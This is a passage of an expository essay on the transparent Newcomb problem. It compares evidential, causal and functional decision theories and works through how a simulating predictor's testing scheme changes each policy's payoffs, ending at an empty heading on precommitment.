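# The transparent Newcomb problem: precommitment, simulation by the predictor, and uncertainty about which copy one is

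## The transparent Newcomb problem and the usual verdicts

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what she believes and wants. The agent faces two boxes. A predictor with an excellent record has already guessed what she will do and, depending on the guess, has either put a large sum in one box or left it empty. In the transparent version, the agent can see what both boxes contain before she chooses.

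The two main theories of rational choice, evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT), lead to opposite choices in the ordinary problem. Most writers hold that they lead to the same choice in the transparent one, and that followers of either theory get only the small sum. This is especially awkward for EDT, whose defenders often point out how well its followers do in the ordinary problem. Whether the usual analysis is right depends partly on how the predictor makes its predictions, which most statements of the problem do not specify.

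### The ordinary problem

According to Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), the physicist William Newcomb devised the problem and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to his colleagues in 1969. Box A holds $1,000. Box B holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only Box B (she "one-boxes") or take both (she "two-boxes"). A predictor put the million in Box B if it expected her to one-box, and left Box B empty if it expected her to two-box. The predictor has since left, and nothing she does now can change what is in the boxes. M stands for the million that may be in Box B, and K for the thousand in Box A.

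In Nozick's original problem, both boxes were opaque and the agent had "enormous confidence" in the predictor, as *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008) points out. Later writers let the agent see the thousand dollars and quantified the agent's confidence. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) make the predictor right 99% of the time.

EDT is the rule that one should choose the act on whose performance one expects the best outcome, given all one's evidence. Let E be everything the agent has observed, let S range over the possible states of Box B (full or empty), and let U(a, S) be the money she gets from act a in state S, assuming she values money in proportion to its amount. The value of an act is then

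V(a) = Σ P(S | a, E) × U(a, S)

where P(S | a, E) is the probability of the state given her evidence and given that she performs the act. CDT is the rule that one should choose the act that causes the best outcome in expectation. Since the act has no causal influence on whether Box B is full, the probability of each state stays the same whichever act she considers:

V(a) = Σ P(S | E) × U(a, S)

The two formulas differ only in that one probability. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* traces the whole disagreement to which states one may use in a common formula for expected utility. Evidentialists want states that are probabilistically independent of the acts, while causalists want states that are causally independent of them. Yudkowsky and Soares express the causal version with computer scientist Judea Pearl's "do" operator, which sets the act to a chosen value and then updates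 only what the act causes.

Under EDT, one-boxing is worth 0.99 × M, or $990,000. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 at one point, which is a slip.) Two-boxing is worth 0.01 × (M + K) + 0.99 × K, or $11,000. The evidentialist therefore one-boxes. A much worse predictor would do, because the advantage of one-boxing under EDT is

[P(full | one-box, E) − P(full | two-box, E)] × M − K

and this is positive as soon as the act shifts the probability of a full box by more than K/M, one part in a thousand. A predictor that is right 50.05% of the time about both sorts of people is exactly at the break-even point.

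Let p be the probability that Box B is full. Under CDT, one-boxing is worth pM and two-boxing is worth pM + K, so two-boxing is better by K whatever the value of p. Gibbard and Harper (1981, first published in 1978) reach this result in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* by asking what would happen if the agent were to perform each act. Dorst's *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory* sets out their calculation, which weights each payoff by the probability of a conditional such as "if she took one box, the million would be there". That conditional is equally probable for both acts.

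Yudkowsky has a good illustration of the case for taking both boxes. Suppose Box B has no back, and a friend of the agent's stands behind it and sees either a million dollars or an empty box. In either case, if the friend could signal and cared only about what the agent took home today, she would signal "take both".

Cases such as the smoking lesion problem are the main reason people defend CDT even though one-boxers get much more money. In this imaginary case, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes people both to love smoking and to get cancer. Smoking is therefore evidence of cancer but doesn't cause it. Under a simple application of EDT, the agent gives up a harmless pleasure to avoid this evidence, which strikes most people as silly. Under CDT, she smokes. Some evidentialists argue that an agent who knows her own inclinations well enough would smoke under EDT too, but their arguments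 (the "tickle defence" is the best known) tend to imply that she would also two-box in Newcomb's problem.

### Making Box B transparent

In the transparent problem, the agent can see inside both boxes before she chooses, as the friend could. The predictor's rule needs restating because she might choose differently depending on whether she sees Box B full or empty. Under the standard rule, which Yudkowsky and Soares share with the entry *Transparent Newcomb's Problem* in the online reference work Arbital, Box B is full if and only if the predictor expects her to one-box on seeing it full. What she would do on seeing it empty doesn't affect whether the box is filled.

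The more obvious rule, "full if and only if she will in fact one-box", fails for an agent who two-boxes when Box B is full and one-boxes when it is empty. If the predictor fills the box, she takes both, and if it leaves the box empty, she takes one, so the predictor is wrong either way. Other rules besides the standard one do work, and it matters a good deal which one the predictor follows.

The predictor must also be fallible, at least as far as the agent knows. With an infallible predictor, an agent looking at a full box would have to give two-boxing a probability of zero, and a probability conditional on an event of probability zero is undefined. Arbital adds that people can check the predictor's track record only in cases where Box B was full. People who found it empty sometimes protest that they would have left the thousand behind had the million been there. Nobody can observe what they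 would have done, but given the predictor's record in the cases that can be checked, they are probably wrong.

Yudkowsky and Soares credit the transparent problem to Gary Drescher, whose book *Good and Real* appeared in 2006, but the basic idea is nearly thirty years older. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, finds it in Gibbard and Harper's paper, where the subject is "to take the contents of the opaque box first and learn what it is" and may then take or leave the thousand. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb’s Problem*, lists further versions by Skyrms, Arntzenius, Meacham, Ahmed and Hedden, published between 1990 and 2015. Greene warns that several older authors, including Gauthier and Parfit, instead use "transparency" to mean that others can predict what the agent will do.

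Suppose the agent sees a full box. Two-boxing gets her M + K, or $1,001,000, and one-boxing gets her M, or $1,000,000. For the causalist, seeing the money only changes the probability p to 1, and two-boxing wins by K at every value of p. If she sees an empty box, two-boxing gets her $1,000 and one-boxing gets her nothing, so the causalist again recommends taking both.

The change makes a large difference for the evidentialist, and the formula for the advantage of one-boxing shows why. In the ordinary problem, her evidence E includes a description of the set-up but not the contents of Box B. The two probabilities in the bracket are 0.99 and 0.01, so one-boxing is ahead by 0.98 × M − K, or $979,000. In the transparent problem, E includes the fact that Box B is full, so the probability that it is full is 1 whichever act she adds to E. The bracket becomes 1 − 1, and the advantage of one-boxing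 is −K.

She still learns something from her act. If she imagines learning that she takes both boxes, she concludes that the predictor made a mistake, not that the box is empty despite what she sees. But she neither gains nor loses money from the predictor's being wrong, so this news doesn't matter to her.

A competent predictor can follow her reasoning, so it expects her to two-box on seeing a full box. It therefore leaves Box B empty, and she collects $1,000. If the predictor is 99% accurate, only about one evidentialist or causalist in a hundred sees a full box.

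Wells describes a case, Viewcomb, in which the agent may look into Box B for free or pay a fee to choose without looking. The predictor forecasts only whether she will one-box or two-box. An evidentialist knows in advance that if she looks, she will two-box whatever she sees, and two-boxing is strong evidence that the box is empty. If she doesn't look, she will one-box. With a predictor that is 90% reliable, choosing without looking is worth $900,000 to her and looking is worth $101,000, so she will pay up to $799,000 not to look. A causalist looks and takes both boxes.

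### Parfit's hitchhiker

A problem that goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit has the same structure without any boxes. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers her a lift to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the deal but can detect lies with 99% accuracy, and dying would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. Should she pay once she has reached the city?

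Once in the city, the causalist refuses to pay, since she is already safe and paying can only cost her money. The evidentialist also refuses, because she already knows she has arrived, and she would learn from paying only that she was $1,000 poorer. Both know in the desert that they would refuse, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves them there.

In Parfit's hitchhiker, the lift corresponds to the million in the transparent Newcomb problem, the fee to the thousand, and arriving in the city to seeing a full box. Yudkowsky and Soares call the two problems precisely equivalent, and according to Arbital there is no known decision theory on which the analogy fails. Yet many people would pay the driver in the first problem and take both boxes in the second. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this to framing, since one story draws attention to a pile of money and the other to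 a death in the desert and the betrayal of someone who saved your life. They conclude that intuitions this sensitive to presentation deserve little trust.

That seems fair, but it doesn't obviously favour one-boxing. Someone who feels sure that the hitchhiker should pay may be responding to the promise and the rescue, and the transparent Newcomb problem has no counterpart to either. If only dollars count, she must set both aside, and she may then become less sure that the hitchhiker should pay rather than more inclined to one-box.

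### Functional and updateless decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares think the agent should pay the driver and should also leave the thousand in Box A, even when she can see the million. Their functional decision theory (FDT) treats a choice as the output of a mathematical function that takes the agent's beliefs and observations as input. An agent following FDT asks which output of that function would give the best outcome, while an agent following CDT asks which physical act would.

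The difference matters when something else depends on the same function. Suppose two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe both add 6,288 and 1,048. Neither affects the other, but if you see one display 7,336, you can be confident about what the other displays. It would be strange to imagine one of them correctly giving a different answer while the other's answer stayed the same. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence, and they hold that a good prediction depends subjunctively on the act it predicts. Ordinary causal dependence is a special case. The lesion in the smoking problem does not depend subjunctively on the choice to smoke, so a follower of FDT can one-box and smoke.

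In the transparent problem, the relevant output is the one for the input "Box B is full". If that output is to one-box, then with probability 0.99 the predictor gets it right, the box is full, and the agent takes M. With probability 0.01 the predictor gets it wrong and the box is empty, so she takes K from Box A, having no reason to leave it. Her expected payoff is $990,010. If the output is to two-box, then with probability 0.99 the box is empty and she gets K, and with probability 0.01 it is full and she gets M + K. Her expected payoff is then only $11,000, so she one-boxes.

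Oddly, she is looking at a full box yet gives weight to a scenario in which she sees an empty one. An evidentialist or causalist would have discarded that scenario once she saw the full box. In FDT, what she sees determines only which input she is now choosing an output for.

Updateless decision theory arrives at the same behaviour by having the agent choose a policy, meaning a rule that gives an act for each thing she might see. She scores whole policies using the probabilities she had before looking, and then does what the best policy prescribes for what she actually sees. Under the standard rule, with a 99% predictor, the four possible policies score as follows:

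| On seeing a full Box B | On seeing an empty Box B | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | Two-box | $990,010 |
| One-box | One-box | $990,000 |
| Two-box | Two-box | $11,000 |
| Two-box | One-box | $10,010 |

Yudkowsky and Soares say that their preferred version of FDT also ranges over policies, though this makes no difference in the cases they discuss. Arbital mentions an older, related theory, timeless decision theory, which does update on what the agent sees. An agent who follows it also one-boxes here, because she reasons that Box B would have been empty had her algorithm given the other output. However, she does not get the highest score in every problem of this kind.

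FDT requires the agent to consider what would be true if a function whose output is fixed by logic had a different output. This is a bit like asking what else would be true if 6,288 and 1,048 did not add up to 7,336. Yudkowsky and Soares have no general account of how to answer such questions, and they concede that this is FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. The gap matters little in Newcomb's problem, where we are told how the prediction varies with the choice. It would matter more if we had to work out whether another party's behaviour depended on our decision or merely correlated with it.

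### "Why ain'cha rich?"

The table recalls an old taunt that one-boxers in the ordinary problem put to two-boxers, "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis replies for the two-boxers that they never had a choice about whether to have a million, because by the time they chose, the predictor had already reserved the riches for the irrational. He borrows the moral from Gibbard and Harper that if someone predicts behaviour well and rewards predicted irrationality richly, then "irrationality will be richly rewarded".

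Lewis concedes with regret that one-boxers don't have to accept that moral. Suppose a predictor promised a million to anyone it expected to do the evidentially irrational thing, whichever that is, and convinced people that its prediction was correct. Doing that thing would then be strong evidence that one would get the million, which would make it evidentially rational and contradict the story. So a one-boxer can consistently deny that a predictor could openly and reliably enrich people for what she regards as irrationality. Lewis calls the dispute a standoff.

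His proof does not carry over to a visible box. It requires the agent to believe, when she chooses, that the prediction is correct whichever act she performs. An agent who sees a full box does not believe that the prediction is correct if she two-boxes. The predictor in the transparent problem openly rewards people who are disposed to one-box on seeing a full box, an act EDT counts as irrational, so the taunt now applies to evidentialists.

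*Riches and Rationality* (Gallow 2019) imagines a conversation between two game-show contestants, Erica, who one-boxes, and Chloe, who two-boxes. They recall an earlier round with two transparent cups. The right cup always held $10, and the left cup held $100 only if the predictor expected the contestant to take the left cup alone. Another contestant, Fred, found $100 in his left cup, took it, and left the $10. Erica and Chloe both found their left cups empty. Erica agrees that Fred should have taken the $10 as well, so Chloe asks why Erica's riches are supposed to be evidence of her good sense if Fred's are not evidence of his.

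Erica answers that Fred faced a different choice, since he could see $100 and she could see that she had nothing. This reasonable answer lets an evidentialist two-box in the transparent problem without embarrassment. But Chloe can say something very similar about the opaque box, that Erica had a million in front of her more often than Chloe did, even if neither of them could see it. Erica wants to compare the average winnings of one-boxers and two-boxers over many rounds. Chloe wants to ask how a one-boxer would have done with the mix of full and empty boxes that a two-boxer can expect. On her comparison, the two-boxer wins every time by the amount in the transparent box.

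Greene thinks arguments like this one are about what to test. He would like decision theorists to work like experimenters, changing one thing while holding the rest constant and recording who does well. In a thought experiment, the description of the case supplies the results. He uses a version of the problem by the philosopher James Joyce, in which a psychologist stops you on your way to the bank and offers you a thousand-dollar bill. Last Friday he paid a million dollars into your account if he expected you to refuse the bill. In the transparent version, he also tells you whether he made the deposit.

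If the experiment varies the act and holds fixed everything the act does not cause, people who take the bill end up $1,000 ahead, whether or not they know about the deposit. If it instead varies the decision theory people follow, and an accurate predictor examines each group, the people whose theory has them refuse the bill tend to have the million. The second experiment is also causal, since following a theory helps cause the prediction. Greene calls theories "success-first" if they are designed to do well when the theory itself is tested, and a success-first theory has its followers refuse the bill in both versions. He also reports that Arntzenius calls people who one-box in the transparent problem "insane". Greene thinks the two sides disagree because they are considering different experiments.

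I would be too quick, though, to infer from a theory's success that each act it prescribes is rational.

*Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, a forum essay, gives the example of someone who earns a reward every time she sincerely believes the conclusion of a fallacious argument. She has good reason to want that disposition, but the arguments are still fallacious. In the same way, being the sort of person who leaves the thousand behind may be worth a great deal, even though leaving it behind wastes $1,000.

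Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some problems reward bad reasoning. A predictor could enrich exactly those people who choose whichever option comes first in the alphabet, but nobody would adopt alphabetical decision theory for that reason. They argue that Newcomb's predictor is different because it responds to what it expects the agent to do, not to how she reaches her decision, so anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box. A critic who replies that one-boxing is irrational, and that the predictor therefore rewards irrationality, assumes the point at issue.

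Wells gives an answer that does not rely on the word "irrational". In a case he calls Bluecomb, an observer puts the million in the opaque box if the agent has blue eyes. Suppose blue-eyed people happen to one-box and everyone else two-boxes. The one-boxers get rich, but only because the million was in their opaque box, and each of them could have had $1,000 more. Now suppose that Newcomb's predictor uses a brain scan and fills the box for people with a certain neural property, which one-boxers tend to have. Wells thinks this case is unfair in the same way. In his view, wealth is a guide to rationality only among agents who had equal opportunities, and the predictor gives agents unequal ones.

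He backs this up with a case in which a fair coin settles what is in the box, so no agent can complain of having worse opportunities than another. The box holds a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice, and the agent can take it for free or buy it for $3,000, which is plainly foolish. But a predictor has set a light according to both the contents and its forecast of her choice, so that an evidentialist who sees the light will buy the box whether the light is on or off. She foresees this, pays $2,000 not to look, and then takes the box for free. On average she loses $1,000, while the causalist, who looks and takes the box for free, gains $1,000. This is a "why ain'cha rich?" argument against EDT, and a better one than the original. It doesn't obviously favor CDT over FDT, since the coin toss doesn't depend on predictions and a follower of FDT would seem to have no reason to buy either.

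The comparison with eye colour is the weak point in Wells's case against one-boxing. An agent's eye colour doesn't depend on what she decides, whereas an accurate prediction would have been different if she had been going to decide differently. Wells would reply that this is true but irrelevant, because the agent can't control the contents of the box by the time she chooses. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that if she counts her decision as hers, she should also count what reliably goes with it. Neither side has an argument here that the other must accept. Both agree that followers of EDT and CDT take both boxes when they know they are looking at a real, full box, and that a good predictor therefore rarely fills the box for them.

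### Indexical uncertainty

That agreement depends on the agent's knowing which agent she is. Indexical uncertainty, also called self-locating or anthropic uncertainty, is not knowing which of several agents with the same experiences one is. Suppose a machine copies a sleeping woman, memories included, and leaves the original in Room 1 and the copy in Room 2, which look the same from inside. Both women wake up knowing all this, but neither knows which room she is in, and no further description of the building would tell her. This uncertainty can affect what she should do. If pressing a button pays her $100 in Room 1 but costs her $20 in Room 2, she has to consider how likely she is to be in each room. At even odds, pressing it is worth $40 on average. An agent looking at a full Box B could be in much the same position if the predictor works by simulating her, since the simulated agent may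 also be looking at a full box.

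## Specifying what the predictor tests

A predictor that works by simulation has to show the simulated agent a scene. In the ordinary problem, Box B is closed, so there is only one scene to simulate. In the transparent problem there are two, one with a full Box B and one with an empty Box B, and the agent may act differently in each. The problem is therefore underspecified if we state only that the predictor foresees the agent's choice. An agent with a single fixed plan can receive nothing or $1,001,000, depending on which scene the predictor simulates.

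### Four policies

Dawn Drescher (2022), in *Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, gives the agent's four possible policies the names in the table below and works out what each earns from a full and from an empty Box B. (She is a different person from Gary Drescher.)

| Policy | On seeing a full Box B | On seeing an empty Box B |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxer | Takes one box, gets M | Takes one box, gets nothing |
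| Two-boxer | Takes both, gets M + K | Takes both, gets K |
| Conformist | Takes one box, gets M | Takes both, gets K |
| Rebel | Takes both, gets M + K | Takes one box, gets nothing |

The conformist does whatever the contents of Box B suggest that the predictor expected, and the rebel does the opposite. Many people who say they would one-box probably mean that they would conform. They would leave the thousand out of respect for the deal if the million were there, but would take it if Box B were empty because they see no reason to leave with nothing. The rebel might have ordinary motives, even though her behavior sounds perverse. She might take both boxes when the million is there because she wants all the money, and refuse the thousand when Box B is empty because she is annoyed.

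Dawn Drescher uses names like "one-boxer" for what an agent turns out to do, not for a trait the agent knows she has. This matters because an agent who already knew she was a one-boxer by nature would learn nothing more from her own act, and the tickle defence would then apply.

### Self-defeating predictions

Suppose the predictor must fill Box B if and only if the agent will in fact one-box. The predictor can't follow this rule with the rebel, who takes both boxes if Box B is full and only Box B if it is empty. With the one-boxer, only a full box satisfies the rule, and with the two-boxer, only an empty one does. With the conformist, either satisfies it, because she takes only Box B if it is full and both boxes if it is empty, as predicted in each case. The rule therefore doesn't determine whether she finds the box full or empty, and the predictor can't be wrong about her. In the ordinary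 problem nobody can be a conformist or a rebel, so exactly one of the two options, full or empty, always satisfies the rule.

A better predictor would not help with the rebel. Even if it knew precisely what she would do in each scene, filling Box B or leaving it empty would reveal its forecast, and she would do the opposite. It could forecast correctly if she never saw the forecast. For example, it could put the million in Box B and seal a note saying "both boxes" in an envelope. The note would be right, but the predictor would have broken its own rule about when to fill the box.

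Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, calls transparent scenarios "not entirely coherent" because the prediction causally affects the choice, unlike in the ordinary problem. This criticism is fair for the simple rule but too harsh if applied to every version of the problem.

Making the predictor fallible doesn't help either. Suppose that a share r of the people who play are rebels and that the predictor is right about everybody else. Its overall accuracy is then 1 − r, so it can have a 99% record only if at most one player in a hundred is a rebel, or if it refuses to play with most rebels. Even a true 99% record gives a rebel no information about her own case, because the predictor is always wrong about her. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) makes a similar point about bare statistics. A rebel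 also falsifies the claim that the box is full in 99% of the cases where the agent one-boxes and empty in 99% of the cases where she two-boxes, even if the claim implies nothing about causation.

MacDermott and colleagues also use causal diagrams to show where the circularity arises. An arrow runs from each thing to whatever depends on it, and the agent's policy is shown separately from her act. If the prediction depends on the act, the arrows form a loop, because the agent sees the box and so her act also depends on the prediction. Causal graphs of this kind can't contain loops. If the prediction depends on the policy instead, arrows run from the policy to the prediction and from both to the act, so there is no loop. They propose as a general principle that an accurate prediction should depend on the agent's policy and not on her act.

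A cruder solution, which they attribute to the philosopher Christopher Meacham, is to stipulate that agents may not follow policies like the rebel's. This makes the story consistent, but the problem is supposed to help us decide what an agent should do, and a person standing in front of the boxes could still do what the stipulation forbids.

### Gary Drescher's repair

Under the standard rule, which Gary Drescher uses in *Good and Real*, the predictor avoids the loop by testing only what the agent would do if she saw the million. The predictor can apply this rule to every agent, because each of the four policies specifies exactly one action for that case.

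The predictor works out that the rebel would take both boxes on seeing the million, so it leaves Box B empty. She sees the empty box, takes only that box and gets nothing. The prediction was about what she would do if she saw the million, which she never did, so her one-boxing does not refute it.

Suppose the predictor mistakenly leaves Box B empty for the conformist, and she takes both boxes. An onlooker who thinks an empty box means "she will take both" would count the prediction as correct. But it is wrong under Gary Drescher's rule, because she would have taken only Box B if she had seen the million in it.

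The same repair works just as well with the other scene. A predictor could ask what the agent would do on seeing Box B empty, and fill it if and only if she would take only Box B. Every policy also specifies what she would do in that case, so the need for consistency doesn't by itself favour the standard rule.

The point of the story favours the standard rule, which rewards people for leaving $1,000 behind when they can see that they already have the million. This is the behaviour people argue about. The rule also fits Parfit's hitchhiker, where the driver wants to know whether the agent would pay once she was in the city. He has no matching question about what she would do if he left her in the desert, because there she has no fee to pay or withhold. The claim that the two problems are equivalent therefore applies to the transparent problem under the standard rule. A predictor that tests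 only what the agent would do on seeing an empty box sets a different problem, even though the boxes look the same.

### Simulation schemes

Dawn Drescher describes several ways a predictor might run its simulations. Each specifies which scenes to simulate and how the simulated acts determine the contents of Box B.

A predictor that runs one simulation picks a scene, shows it to a simulated copy of the agent, and fills Box B if the copy takes one box. Gary Drescher's rule uses a scene in which Box B is full. Under this rule, the predictor can't distinguish a conformist from a one-boxer, or a rebel from a two-boxer, because each pair differs only in what they do when the box is empty. If the scene shows an empty box, the predictor can't distinguish a rebel from a one-boxer, or a conformist from a two-boxer.

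With two simulations, the predictor shows one copy a full box and another an empty box, and so learns the whole policy. It fills Box B if both copies take one box and leaves it empty if both take two. The order of the simulations makes no difference. If the copies choose differently, the predictor needs a default rule for what to put in Box B. Dawn Drescher considers an empty box the more natural default but doesn't argue for it at length.

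The scheme that she labels "1.5" saves some work. The predictor begins with one scene and goes on to the other only if it has to:

1. It shows a copy a full box, say. If the copy takes one box, then a full box would go with a correct prediction, so the predictor fills the real Box B and stops.
2. If the copy takes both, a full box would go with a wrong prediction, so the predictor shows another copy an empty box. If that copy takes both, an empty box would go with a correct prediction, and the predictor leaves the real Box B empty.
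3. If that copy takes one box, neither way of filling Box B would be correct, and the predictor uses its default.

If the predictor begins with an empty box, the steps are the same in reverse. If the copy takes both boxes, the predictor stops at once and leaves the real Box B empty.

In effect, the predictor searches for contents that satisfy the simple rule from the previous section, "full if and only if she will in fact one-box", and stops at the first it finds. For a one-boxer or a two-boxer, only one answer is possible, and the predictor finds it. For a conformist, both contents satisfy the rule, so the predictor takes whichever it tries first. For a rebel, neither does, so the search fails. If the order is random, one-boxers and two-boxers need one and a half simulations on average, while a conformist always needs one and a rebel always needs two.

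Dawn Drescher also mentions the reverse arrangement, in which the predictor runs the second simulation only if the copy's first choice fits the scene the copy saw. She calls this odd but almost equivalent. The reversal swaps how the predictor handles the two awkward policies. It now always runs a second simulation of the conformist and has to use the default, while the rebel's result depends on which scene comes first.

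### What each policy earns

Dawn Drescher's post lists what goes into Box B for each policy under each scheme, but it doesn't give the payoffs. The payoffs below, including the averages for the "1.5" scheme, combine her lists with the first table, which shows what each policy earns from given contents. They assume that the predictor simulates perfectly and, in the "1.5" scheme, is equally likely to begin with either scene.

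| What the predictor tests | One-boxer | Two-boxer | Conformist | Rebel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full box only | M | K | M | 0 |
| Empty box only | M | K | K | M + K |
| Both, default empty | M | K | K | 0 |
| Both, default full | M | K | M | M + K |
| "1.5", default empty | M | K | $500,500 on average | 0 |
| "1.5", default full | M | K | $500,500 on average | M + K |

The rebel's entries most need checking. When the predictor tests only the empty box, her copy takes that box and leaves the thousand, so the predictor fills the real Box B. The rebel then sees a million dollars and takes both boxes, for $1,001,000. When the predictor tests only the full box, her copy takes both, so the predictor leaves the real box empty, and she takes only that box and gets nothing. The conformist averages (M + K)/2 under "1.5" because she gets M if the predictor begins with a full box and K if it begins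 with an empty one.

The ex ante optimal policy is the one with the highest expected payoff as judged before the agent has observed anything, counting the policy's effect on the prediction. Under the standard rule, that policy includes one-boxing on a full box, but this does not hold for every version of the transparent problem. If the predictor tests only the empty box, or tests both and fills Box B by default, the best policy is the rebel's, and the rebel takes both boxes when she sees the million. She gets the million because she is willing to take only Box B when it is empty and leave with nothing. With a perfect predictor, she never has to do this outside a simulation.

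The same pattern holds when the predictor is fallible. If it tests only the empty box and is right 99% of the time, the rebel has the highest expected payoff, $990,990, and the conformist the lowest, $10,990. Under the standard rule with the same accuracy, the conformist comes first and the rebel last. The one-boxer's expected payoff is the same under both rules, and so is the two-boxer's.

An agent who doesn't know the scheme still has a good reason to be a plain one-boxer. In the table she gets M in every row, while the rebel gets either M + K or nothing. If q is the probability that the scheme favours the rebel, the rebel's policy is worth q(M + K), which exceeds M only if q is above 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%. So the rebel's policy is better only for someone who is almost certain how the predictor works. The usual statements of the problem don't give the agent enough information for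 that unless they spell out the rule.

The two-boxer gets K in every row. So if followers of causal and evidential decision theory take both boxes whatever they see, as is usually held, they get only K under all of these schemes.

To get M + K, more than any of the four policies yields under the standard rule, an agent would have to take one box in the simulation and both boxes in reality. She can do this only if she can tell the two situations apart, because otherwise she has to do the same thing in both. Dawn Drescher considers someone who has privately resolved to two-box and then sees the million. That person may be in a simulation and should then take one box, or their copy may already have taken one box, in which case they can safely take both.

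### Choosing a default

The choice of default affects only conformists and rebels, but it can be worth a million dollars to them. Either default leads to a correct prediction for the conformist, but neither does for the rebel, so the predictor cannot always be right as long as Box B has only two possible states.

Dawn Drescher suggests a third arrangement in which both boxes are empty. The predictor could reserve it for everyone whose choice depends on what they see, in which case conformists and rebels both get nothing and the payoffs become M, K, 0, 0. Or it could reserve it for rebels and toss a coin for conformists, who would then average $500,500. In either case, two empty boxes mean that the predictor could not truthfully show the agent a prediction, rather than that it predicts she will take both. The first rule suits a predictor who wants to discourage people from adjusting their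 choice to the contents, but it is a little harsh on the conformist, who gets nothing even though she would have left the thousand behind if she had seen the million.

The earliest discussion of the ordinary problem included a rule of this kind. As Neal notes, Nozick specified that the predictor leaves Box B empty if the agent chooses at random. Neal thinks this rule is unmotivated, and writes that one might as well empty the box for anybody whose deliberation involves logarithms. His objection to Nozick is reasonable, since people do randomise in games and nothing in the ordinary story rules it out. The objection is weaker against a default for rebels, because no display would be correct for them, and the problem is incomplete until somebody specifies what the predictor does.

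### Coin tosses and stock prices

Randomising creates a similar gap in the transparent problem. Suppose that on seeing a full box the agent will toss a coin that no simulation can reproduce, and will take only one box with probability p. A predictor that runs one simulation of the full box then fills the real one with probability p. Neal describes a rule of Scott Aaronson's that gives the same result. The randomiser does badly because any reduction in p lowers her expected winnings from the million by far more than it raises her expected winnings from the thousand.

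Dawn Drescher also lists a scheme in which the predictor runs many simulations. She points out that it would need a separate policy for agents who take one box only most of the time, but doesn't propose one. The obvious policy, following the majority, is easy to exploit. If an agent takes one box with probability p = 0.6 and the predictor runs a thousand simulations, most of the copies will almost certainly take one box, so the agent will almost certainly see a full Box B. The agent then takes the extra $1,000 four times in ten and averages about $1,000,400, which is more than a one-boxer gets. Nozick's rule would prevent this.

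The agent can also let her choice depend on something the predictor can foresee but she cannot. Arbital credits Yudkowsky and Jack LaSota with a scheme in which she resolves to take one box if and only if the stock market ends the day higher. If she finds Box B full, a good predictor must expect the market to rise. She can borrow money, bet on the rise, and take only Box B in the evening. The forecast may be worth more to her than the million. An empty box is less reliable evidence that the market will fall, because under the standard rule its contents depend on what she would have done on seeing it full. She can bet on a fall only if her trades don't affect the market and she would have made the same resolution whether the box was full or empty.

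To provide this service, a predictor would have to simulate the stock market as well as the agent. Neal makes the related point that a predictor that simulates someone's thoughts also has to simulate her surroundings, perhaps down to the coins she tosses. A full statement of the problem would have to specify how much of the world the simulation includes, as well as which boxes the copy sees.

### Who sees the full box?

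The transparent problem usually begins with the statement that the agent sees a million dollars in Box B. Chris Leong, in *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing*, asks how literally to take this. He assumes the standard rule and a perfect predictor, so an agent who would take both boxes on seeing the million never sees it. Read literally, the problem is therefore trivial, because an agent who sees the million can only be one who will take one box.

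To give the agent a real choice again, one has to relax an assumption. Leong lists three candidates: that the agent is really in front of a full box, that the money is there only if the predictor expects her to one-box, and that the predictor is perfect. He thinks that people normally relax the first, often without saying so, by reading "you see a full box" as "you or a simulation of you sees a full box". Two-boxing is then consistent with the other two assumptions, because the agent's simulation sees a full box and takes both, while she sees an empty one. The agent can compare getting M with getting at most K, so one-boxing is clearly better.

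Leong accepts this reading but wants people to acknowledge that it is an interpretation. One commenter objected that there was nothing to justify, and wrote a short computer program to show that two-boxing is a consistent outcome. Leong replied that even a correct program needs an argument that it represents the problem as stated. In his view, social convention determines what counts as the same problem, so no proof can settle the question. The commenter then agreed that they had no real dispute.

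Leong is right about the narrow case he describes, but whether a literal reading leaves anything to decide depends on the predictor's accuracy and on what it tests. If the predictor is fallible, a two-boxer occasionally sees a full box and, even on the literal reading, has a choice to make. If a perfect predictor departs from the standard rule and tests only the response to an empty box, the rebel sees a real million and takes both boxes, and no part of the story is false.

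Participants in the same exchange also disagree about whether the agent might be the simulation. Leong says that people who claim this are confused. He argues that the predictor may need to reproduce only the parts of her mind that make the decision, and that a copy that makes the same decisions could differ from her in every other respect. He describes the case from the view of an outside observer, who can tell the two apart, and doesn't claim that the agent could do so from the inside.

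Some commenters thought the distinction between an agent and a simulation of her didn't matter. One held that a perfect simulation makes every relevant decision exactly as the agent does, so it may as well be her. Another argued that there is no sharp line between a person and a simulation, since one could replace her neurons with tiny machines one at a time and then move the whole system into software. This commenter concluded that decision theory can't have separate rules for people and simulations. Leong replied that if he sold a CD with a forged signature that matched the singer's atom for atom, and said the singer had signed it, he would still be lying.

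The autograph example shows that two things can have different histories even if nobody could tell them apart by inspection, but it doesn't show what someone should do if she can't work out which of the two she is. Still, Leong's point about partial copies is serious. Every entry in the payoff table would be the same if the "copy" were a bare calculation that took "Box B is full" as its input and returned "one box" or "both", without anyone seeing anything. Indexical uncertainty also requires the simulated agent to have an experience of looking at the box, one similar enough to the real agent's that neither can tell which one she is.

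## Adding a chance to commit before the boxes are seen

An evidentialist who knows that she will soon face the transparent boxes can work out that she will take both boxes whatever she sees, that the predictor will foresee this, and that she will leave with $1,000. She can want to change this outcome without wondering whether she is a simulation. Friends of Dawn Drescher suggested that an agent following EDT would notice this bad outcome and precommit. To precommit is to bind her later choice, or change its payoffs, before she sees the boxes. Before she learns what is in Box B, she must therefore both understand the situation and have an opportunity to commit.

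### The escrow

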